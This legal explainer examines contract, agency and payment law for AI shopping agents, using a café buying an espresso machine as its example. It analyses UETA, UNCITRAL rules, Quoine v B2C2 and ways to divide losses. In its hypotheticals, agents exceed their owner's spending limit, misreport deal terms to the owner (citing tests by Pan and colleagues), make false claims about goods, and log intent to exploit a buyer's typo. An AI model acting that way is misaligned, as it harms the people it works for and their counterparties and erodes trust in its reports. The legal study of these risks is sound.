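Section 9 attributes a message to a person if it was that person's act. The comments treat a program as a tool through which a person acts, so an agent's messages can be attributed to its owner. One example in the comments is a computer that sends a purchase order when stock runs low. The owner could still show that a hacker sent the message, and a signed mandate would be evidence on that point.

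The Act's drafters assumed that an electronic agent would do only what it was programmed to do. They also foresaw programs that act autonomously, and left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent to cover them. An LLM agent probably qualifies, although the Act was not written with one in mind. The ordinary rules of sale also apply. In the US, a sale of goods for $500 or more generally needs a signed record that states the quantity, and the record can be electronic.

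The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it, but it expressly covers systems that can respond differently to the same input, as language models do. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, article 7 attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefits. The café's supplier may run the software, but the owner set the limits and gets the machine, so the purchase is hers even if the result surprises her.

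### When a party can undo an error

Section 10 of UETA includes a right to undo mistakes. If the owner orders 1,000 boxes of filters from a dealer's agent when she meant 100, she can cancel, provided the agent gave her no chance, such as a confirmation screen, to prevent or correct the error. She must notify the dealer promptly, return the filters and not have benefited from them.

This right belongs to an individual who makes an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" (Arizona Legislature, *44-7010. Effect of change or error*), so it doesn't cover a deal in which both sides used agents. The official comments confirm that it doesn't cover an electronic agent's own error.

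Another part of section 10 can apply between two agents if the parties agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. Suppose both agents must read back every price. The café's agent sends $3,700, a fault changes this to $7,300, and the dealer's software skips the read-back. The café can avoid the order because it followed the procedure and the dealer didn't. If the café's agent had itself offered $7,300 by mistake, a read-back would not have revealed the error, and the general law of mistake would apply.

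UNCITRAL's article 8 comes closer to protecting the café, but it is optional for countries that enact the model law, and the parties can exclude it by agreement. Under it, the dealer couldn't rely on an action by the café's agent if the café could not reasonably have expected the action and the dealer knew, or should have known, that the café did not expect it. The article would probably cover an offer of $37,000 for the espresso machine, but it would not cover one of $4,200, because many cafés might pay that much and the dealer has never seen the café's limit.

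### Actual and apparent authority

Contract law has long dealt with human buyers who exceed their instructions. An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has led the agent to believe is allowed, and *apparent authority* to do what the principal's conduct has led the other side reasonably to believe is allowed. Suppose a café owner regularly sends an employee to buy equipment, and he pays a dealer $4,200 despite a private limit of $4,000. He lacked actual authority, but he had apparent authority, so the contract binds the café unless the dealer knew about the limit.

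Lawyers disagree about whether these rules fit software. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential 2006 summary of US law, treats an agent as a person. A program can't consent to act for anyone, owes no legal duty of loyalty and has no money to repay the excess. But apparent authority depends on what the owner did and what the dealer believed, and a court could examine both without treating the program as a person. A language model also has discretion that a vending machine lacks, so the limits on its authority are more relevant.

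The two approaches usually give the same result for an ordinary overspend, but they can differ when a deal is unusual. Suppose the café's agent signs a five-year lease for the machine. Under agency law, the dealer would have to show that the owner's conduct made it reasonable to think a shopping agent could do this. If the agent is only a tool, the lease is the owner's own act, and she has to rely on the rules about mistake to escape it.

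Keeping the $4,000 limit private also weakens the owner's legal position, because a dealer can't be expected to respect a limit it has never seen. Showing the dealer a limit of $3,700 would protect her as well as help the café's agent bargain, because the dealer would be on notice that any higher price needed her approval.

### Two trading programs and a price 250 times the market's

The leading case on mistakes in trades between programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also the main trader supplying it with offers. B2C2, an English company, traded there using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely himself.

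On April 13, 2017, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing orders, and offers dwindled over six days. The exchange's software then calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

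B2C2's software also lacked market data by then, and Boonen had programmed it to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether when it had none. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued, relying on the exchange's term that filled orders were irreversible.

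Quoine argued that the trades were void for mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known about the mistake and behaved unconscionably. No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted.

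Four of the five judges focused on the programmer because both programs were deterministic, unlike a language model, so what they did reflected choices people had made earlier. The judges asked whether Boonen had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would accept his price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. They accepted the trial judge's finding that he had not. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to keep the software running and protect his company, and he had already reduced it twice.

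The majority also held that the buyers were not mistaken about any term of the contract. The programs had set the price as designed, and the buyers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly. Quoine was therefore liable for breach of contract, but B2C2 lost its claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

Jonathan Mance, who dissented, called computers "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would at once have seen a fundamental error. B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine the morning after the trades about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought fairness required letting Quoine reverse the trades, since nobody else had relied on them.

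Mance's test suits language models better. If the café's agent bids $37,000, no programmer chose that figure, so a court applying the majority's test may find no relevant state of mind. The majority partly anticipated this problem by extending their inquiry to the person running the program and anything that person learns before the contract is made. A dealer that notices at noon that its agent is accepting absurd bids, and leaves it running, could not plead ignorance. A dealer that never checks would be in a stronger position, unless a court decided that it had deliberately avoided finding out.

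Suppose instead that only the dealer's agent notices the mistake, and its log reads "buyer has misplaced a decimal point; accept quickly". What a human employee learns on the job generally counts as the employer's knowledge. It isn't settled whether what a program records in its log counts in the same way. UNCITRAL considered a rule about the state of mind behind automated actions but left the matter to judges.

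### Three disputes over the espresso machine

In the first dispute, the café's agent exceeds its $4,000 limit. The likely result depends on what the dealer knew:

| Price the agent accepts | What the dealer knew | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| $4,200 | Nothing about the limit | The café has to honour the deal |
| $4,200 | The owner had shown it the limit | The café has a good defence |
| $37,000 | Nothing about the limit, but the price is ten times the usual one | The café has a good case for undoing the deal |

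The wallet's spending limit doesn't change these results. If it blocks the $4,200 payment after the agent has accepted, the café may have broken a valid contract. A dealer that resells the machine for $3,900 could generally claim the $300 difference plus its costs. The owner can prevent this by having her agent state in every offer that no contract exists until the wallet approves the payment.

In the second dispute, the dealer's agent says a cracked boiler is sound. The dealer can't blame its software. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about a bereavement fare, and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. That small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but UETA's attribution rule and UNCITRAL's article 10 support the same conclusion.

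Under US sales law, a statement of fact that forms part of the bargain is an *express warranty*, even if nobody meant to deceive. If the machine is worth $3,700 with a sound boiler and $2,700 with a cracked one, the café can claim $1,000. Fraud would be harder to prove, because the café would have to show that someone knew the claim was false or didn't care whether it was true, and the claim may have been a model error. The café also has to prove what the dealer's agent wrote, and a clause in the final contract may exclude earlier statements, so it is safer to have the claim included in the signed checkout.

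The café is worse off if its agent never asked. In *Smith v Hughes*, an English case from 1871 that the Singapore judges relied on, a buyer wanted old oats and got new ones. The court held that a seller who merely stays silent about the buyer's wrong assumption can still enforce the sale. In the United States, a dealer normally makes an implied promise that the goods are fit for ordinary use, but selling the machine "as is" usually removes that promise.

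In the third dispute, the owner taps "yes" between two customers without reading the approval request, which states that the machine suits only one barista and that she cannot return it. A person who signs without reading is generally bound. Section 10 is unlikely to help, because she made her error in dealing with her own agent, and the approval screen gave her a chance to correct it.

The result changes if someone misled her. If the dealer's agent lied about the boiler, the warranty still applies despite her haste. If her own agent misreported the terms, as agents sometimes did in the tests by Pan and colleagues, a dealer that didn't know can still enforce the deal. Her complaint is then against the agent's supplier, whose terms may limit how much the supplier has to pay.

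### Getting the payment back

Disputing the payment may be quicker for the owner than suing. She can say she never authorised it, or that the dealer didn't deliver what it promised.

US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. The limit generally applies to business cards too, although a company with ten or more cards from one issuer can agree to different terms. Use is unauthorised only if the person who used the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. A thief's purchase clearly meets this definition, but the café agent's purchase probably doesn't, because the owner gave the agent access to the card and received the espresso machine.

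Bank accounts have different rules. US federal protections for electronic transfers cover only personal accounts, so they don't apply to the café's business account. Even on a personal account, a payment generally counts as authorised if the holder gave someone the means to make it and hasn't yet told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. Because these rules refer to a "person", it is arguable how they apply when a program exceeds its instructions. In the UK, very small businesses have the same protection as consumers, and whether a payment was authorised depends on whether the payer consented in the way agreed with the bank. An owner who agreed that her agent's signature would count as consent may find it hard to deny later that she consented.

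A complaint about the machine itself avoids this problem. Card networks let buyers request a *chargeback*, which reverses a payment, when goods don't arrive or don't match their description. The owner can admit that she authorised the purchase and still dispute the payment because the boiler is cracked. But a chargeback doesn't settle the legal claims, so the dealer can still sue for the price, and the café can still sue under the warranty if it loses the chargeback.

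### When the approver takes the blame

A signed approval makes it easy to blame the owner. When a badly designed automated system fails, a person with little real control over it can take the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Tomašev and colleagues raise the same concern about people whom companies add to a delegation chain mainly to take responsibility.

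Suppose the owner gets 30 requests a day, each reading only "accept offer 2?" Her supplier can truthfully say that she approved every purchase. But an approval is weak evidence that someone exercised judgement, because most testers in Anthropic's approval study let a dangerous command through. A fairer test would be whether she could see the relevant facts, had time to consider them and could have changed the terms.

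There is also an economic reason to look beyond the signature. Suppose the supplier could show the missing facts for $2 per purchase, preventing a $400 mistake in one purchase out of 50. That would save an average of $8 per purchase. Finding the same facts herself would take $20 of the owner's time. The supplier can prevent the mistake more cheaply, but if the owner bears every loss, the supplier saves $2 by leaving the facts out. The argument is weaker when the owner ignored a clear request, because she could then have prevented the loss most easily.

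### Proposals for dividing the loss

The simplest proposal puts the loss on the *deployer*, the person or business that uses the agent. UNCITRAL starts from the principle that a business using an automated system in trade bears the risk of its output. The deployer chooses the agent, sets its limits and benefits from it, while the other side can't see how it works. The rule also lets a dealer accept an order without investigating the software behind it. But a café owner who deploys an agent can't inspect its language model either. Unless her contract lets her recover the loss from the supplier, the supplier has less reason to fix faults, even though it is best placed to do so.

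Product liability law is unlikely to fill this gap. The EU's revised directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates only individuals, for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't help a café that overpaid for a machine.

Tomašev and colleagues propose passing responsibility along a chain of agents. Each agent answers to the one that hired it and must check the work of any agent it hires. Legally, the companies behind the agents would owe any compensation. Suppose a booking agent hired by the freight agent reserves a van for Saturday instead of Thursday, and the café loses $300 in sales. The café would claim from the freight company, which would claim from the booking company. The café doesn't have to know that the booking company exists, and the freight company has a reason to choose its subcontractors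 carefully.

However, how much each party recovers depends on the contracts in the chain. If the freight company limits compensation to its $150 fee, the café recovers half its loss. For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and get new authority from a human. A small freight company might reasonably refuse that liability, and the decision would then return to the owner.

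Insurance could cover losses that no other party can afford. If an agent makes a $400 mistake in one purchase out of 50, the expected loss is $8 per purchase, and an insurer might charge $10. The café would replace an occasional large loss with a small predictable cost. An insurer that covers thousands of cafés could also test agents and charge less for the reliable ones, which no single café could do. But agents that share a model can all make the same mistake at once. If 10,000 insured cafés each bought one machine and a faulty update caused a $400 mistake in every purchase, the insurer would owe $4 million after collecting $100,000. Insured owners may also check their agents less carefully, so a policy would probably leave them to pay part of each loss.

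The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, published model rules in 2025 on digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Under these rules, the assistant's actions bind the consumer, who keeps the usual consumer rights. Suppliers would also have to give users control over the assistant and disclose conflicts of interest. The case for such rules is strongest when the supplier earns a commission from sellers, because a shopper has almost no other way to discover that her assistant favours expensive goods. No one can rely on the rules until legislators adopt them, and they would not cover a café buying equipment for its business, because the café is not a consumer.

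### What regulators said in 2026

On March 9, 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* for businesses that use agents to answer customers, recommend products or process refunds. The guidance says these businesses are responsible if an agent does something illegal. According to the law firm Ashurst's *Free agent?* (2026), the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover, and the law applies in the same way when a misleading claim comes from software.

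If the dealer sold espresso machines to households in Britain, an invented claim about a boiler could therefore lead to a fine as well as a refund. The guidance is less useful to the café because it concerns consumers and is addressed to businesses that use agents to deal with their customers. It does not settle whether a buyer can get her money back if her own agent overspends.

The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) announces a joint statement of October 30, 2026 by the members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum on protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy. The forum includes the CMA and the UK regulators for finance, data protection and communications.

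### Terms to agree before the agents start

Courts have decided little about language-model agents, so the parties can save themselves trouble by agreeing in advance who is bound and who bears the loss. UNCITRAL encourages such agreements, and its model law leaves room for trading platforms' own rules on reversing erroneous deals. Quoine tried to rely on such a rule, which allowed it to cancel trades at an "aberrant value". The rule was in a risk statement on Quoine's website, and the courts held that the statement was not part of its contract with B2C2.

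| Term | Agreed with | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| No contract exists until the wallet approves the payment | Dealer | The agent accepts a price it cannot pay |
| Any price above $3,700 needs the owner's signature | Dealer | The dealer claims it relied on the agent's apparent authority |
| The seller's written answers about condition are part of the contract | Dealer | A later clause excludes what the dealer's agent said |
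| Either side can cancel within 24 hours if the price is more than twice, or less than half, the average of three listings | Dealer or marketplace | Nobody can prove what the other side knew |
| The supplier repays any amount spent above the written limit | Agent's supplier | The café has to honour a deal it never allowed |

A large supplier is unlikely to negotiate its terms with one café, so the owner may have to choose between suppliers based on this term, as she would on price. The dealer has more reason to agree, because the cancellation rule also protects it if its own agent sells a $3,700 machine for $37.
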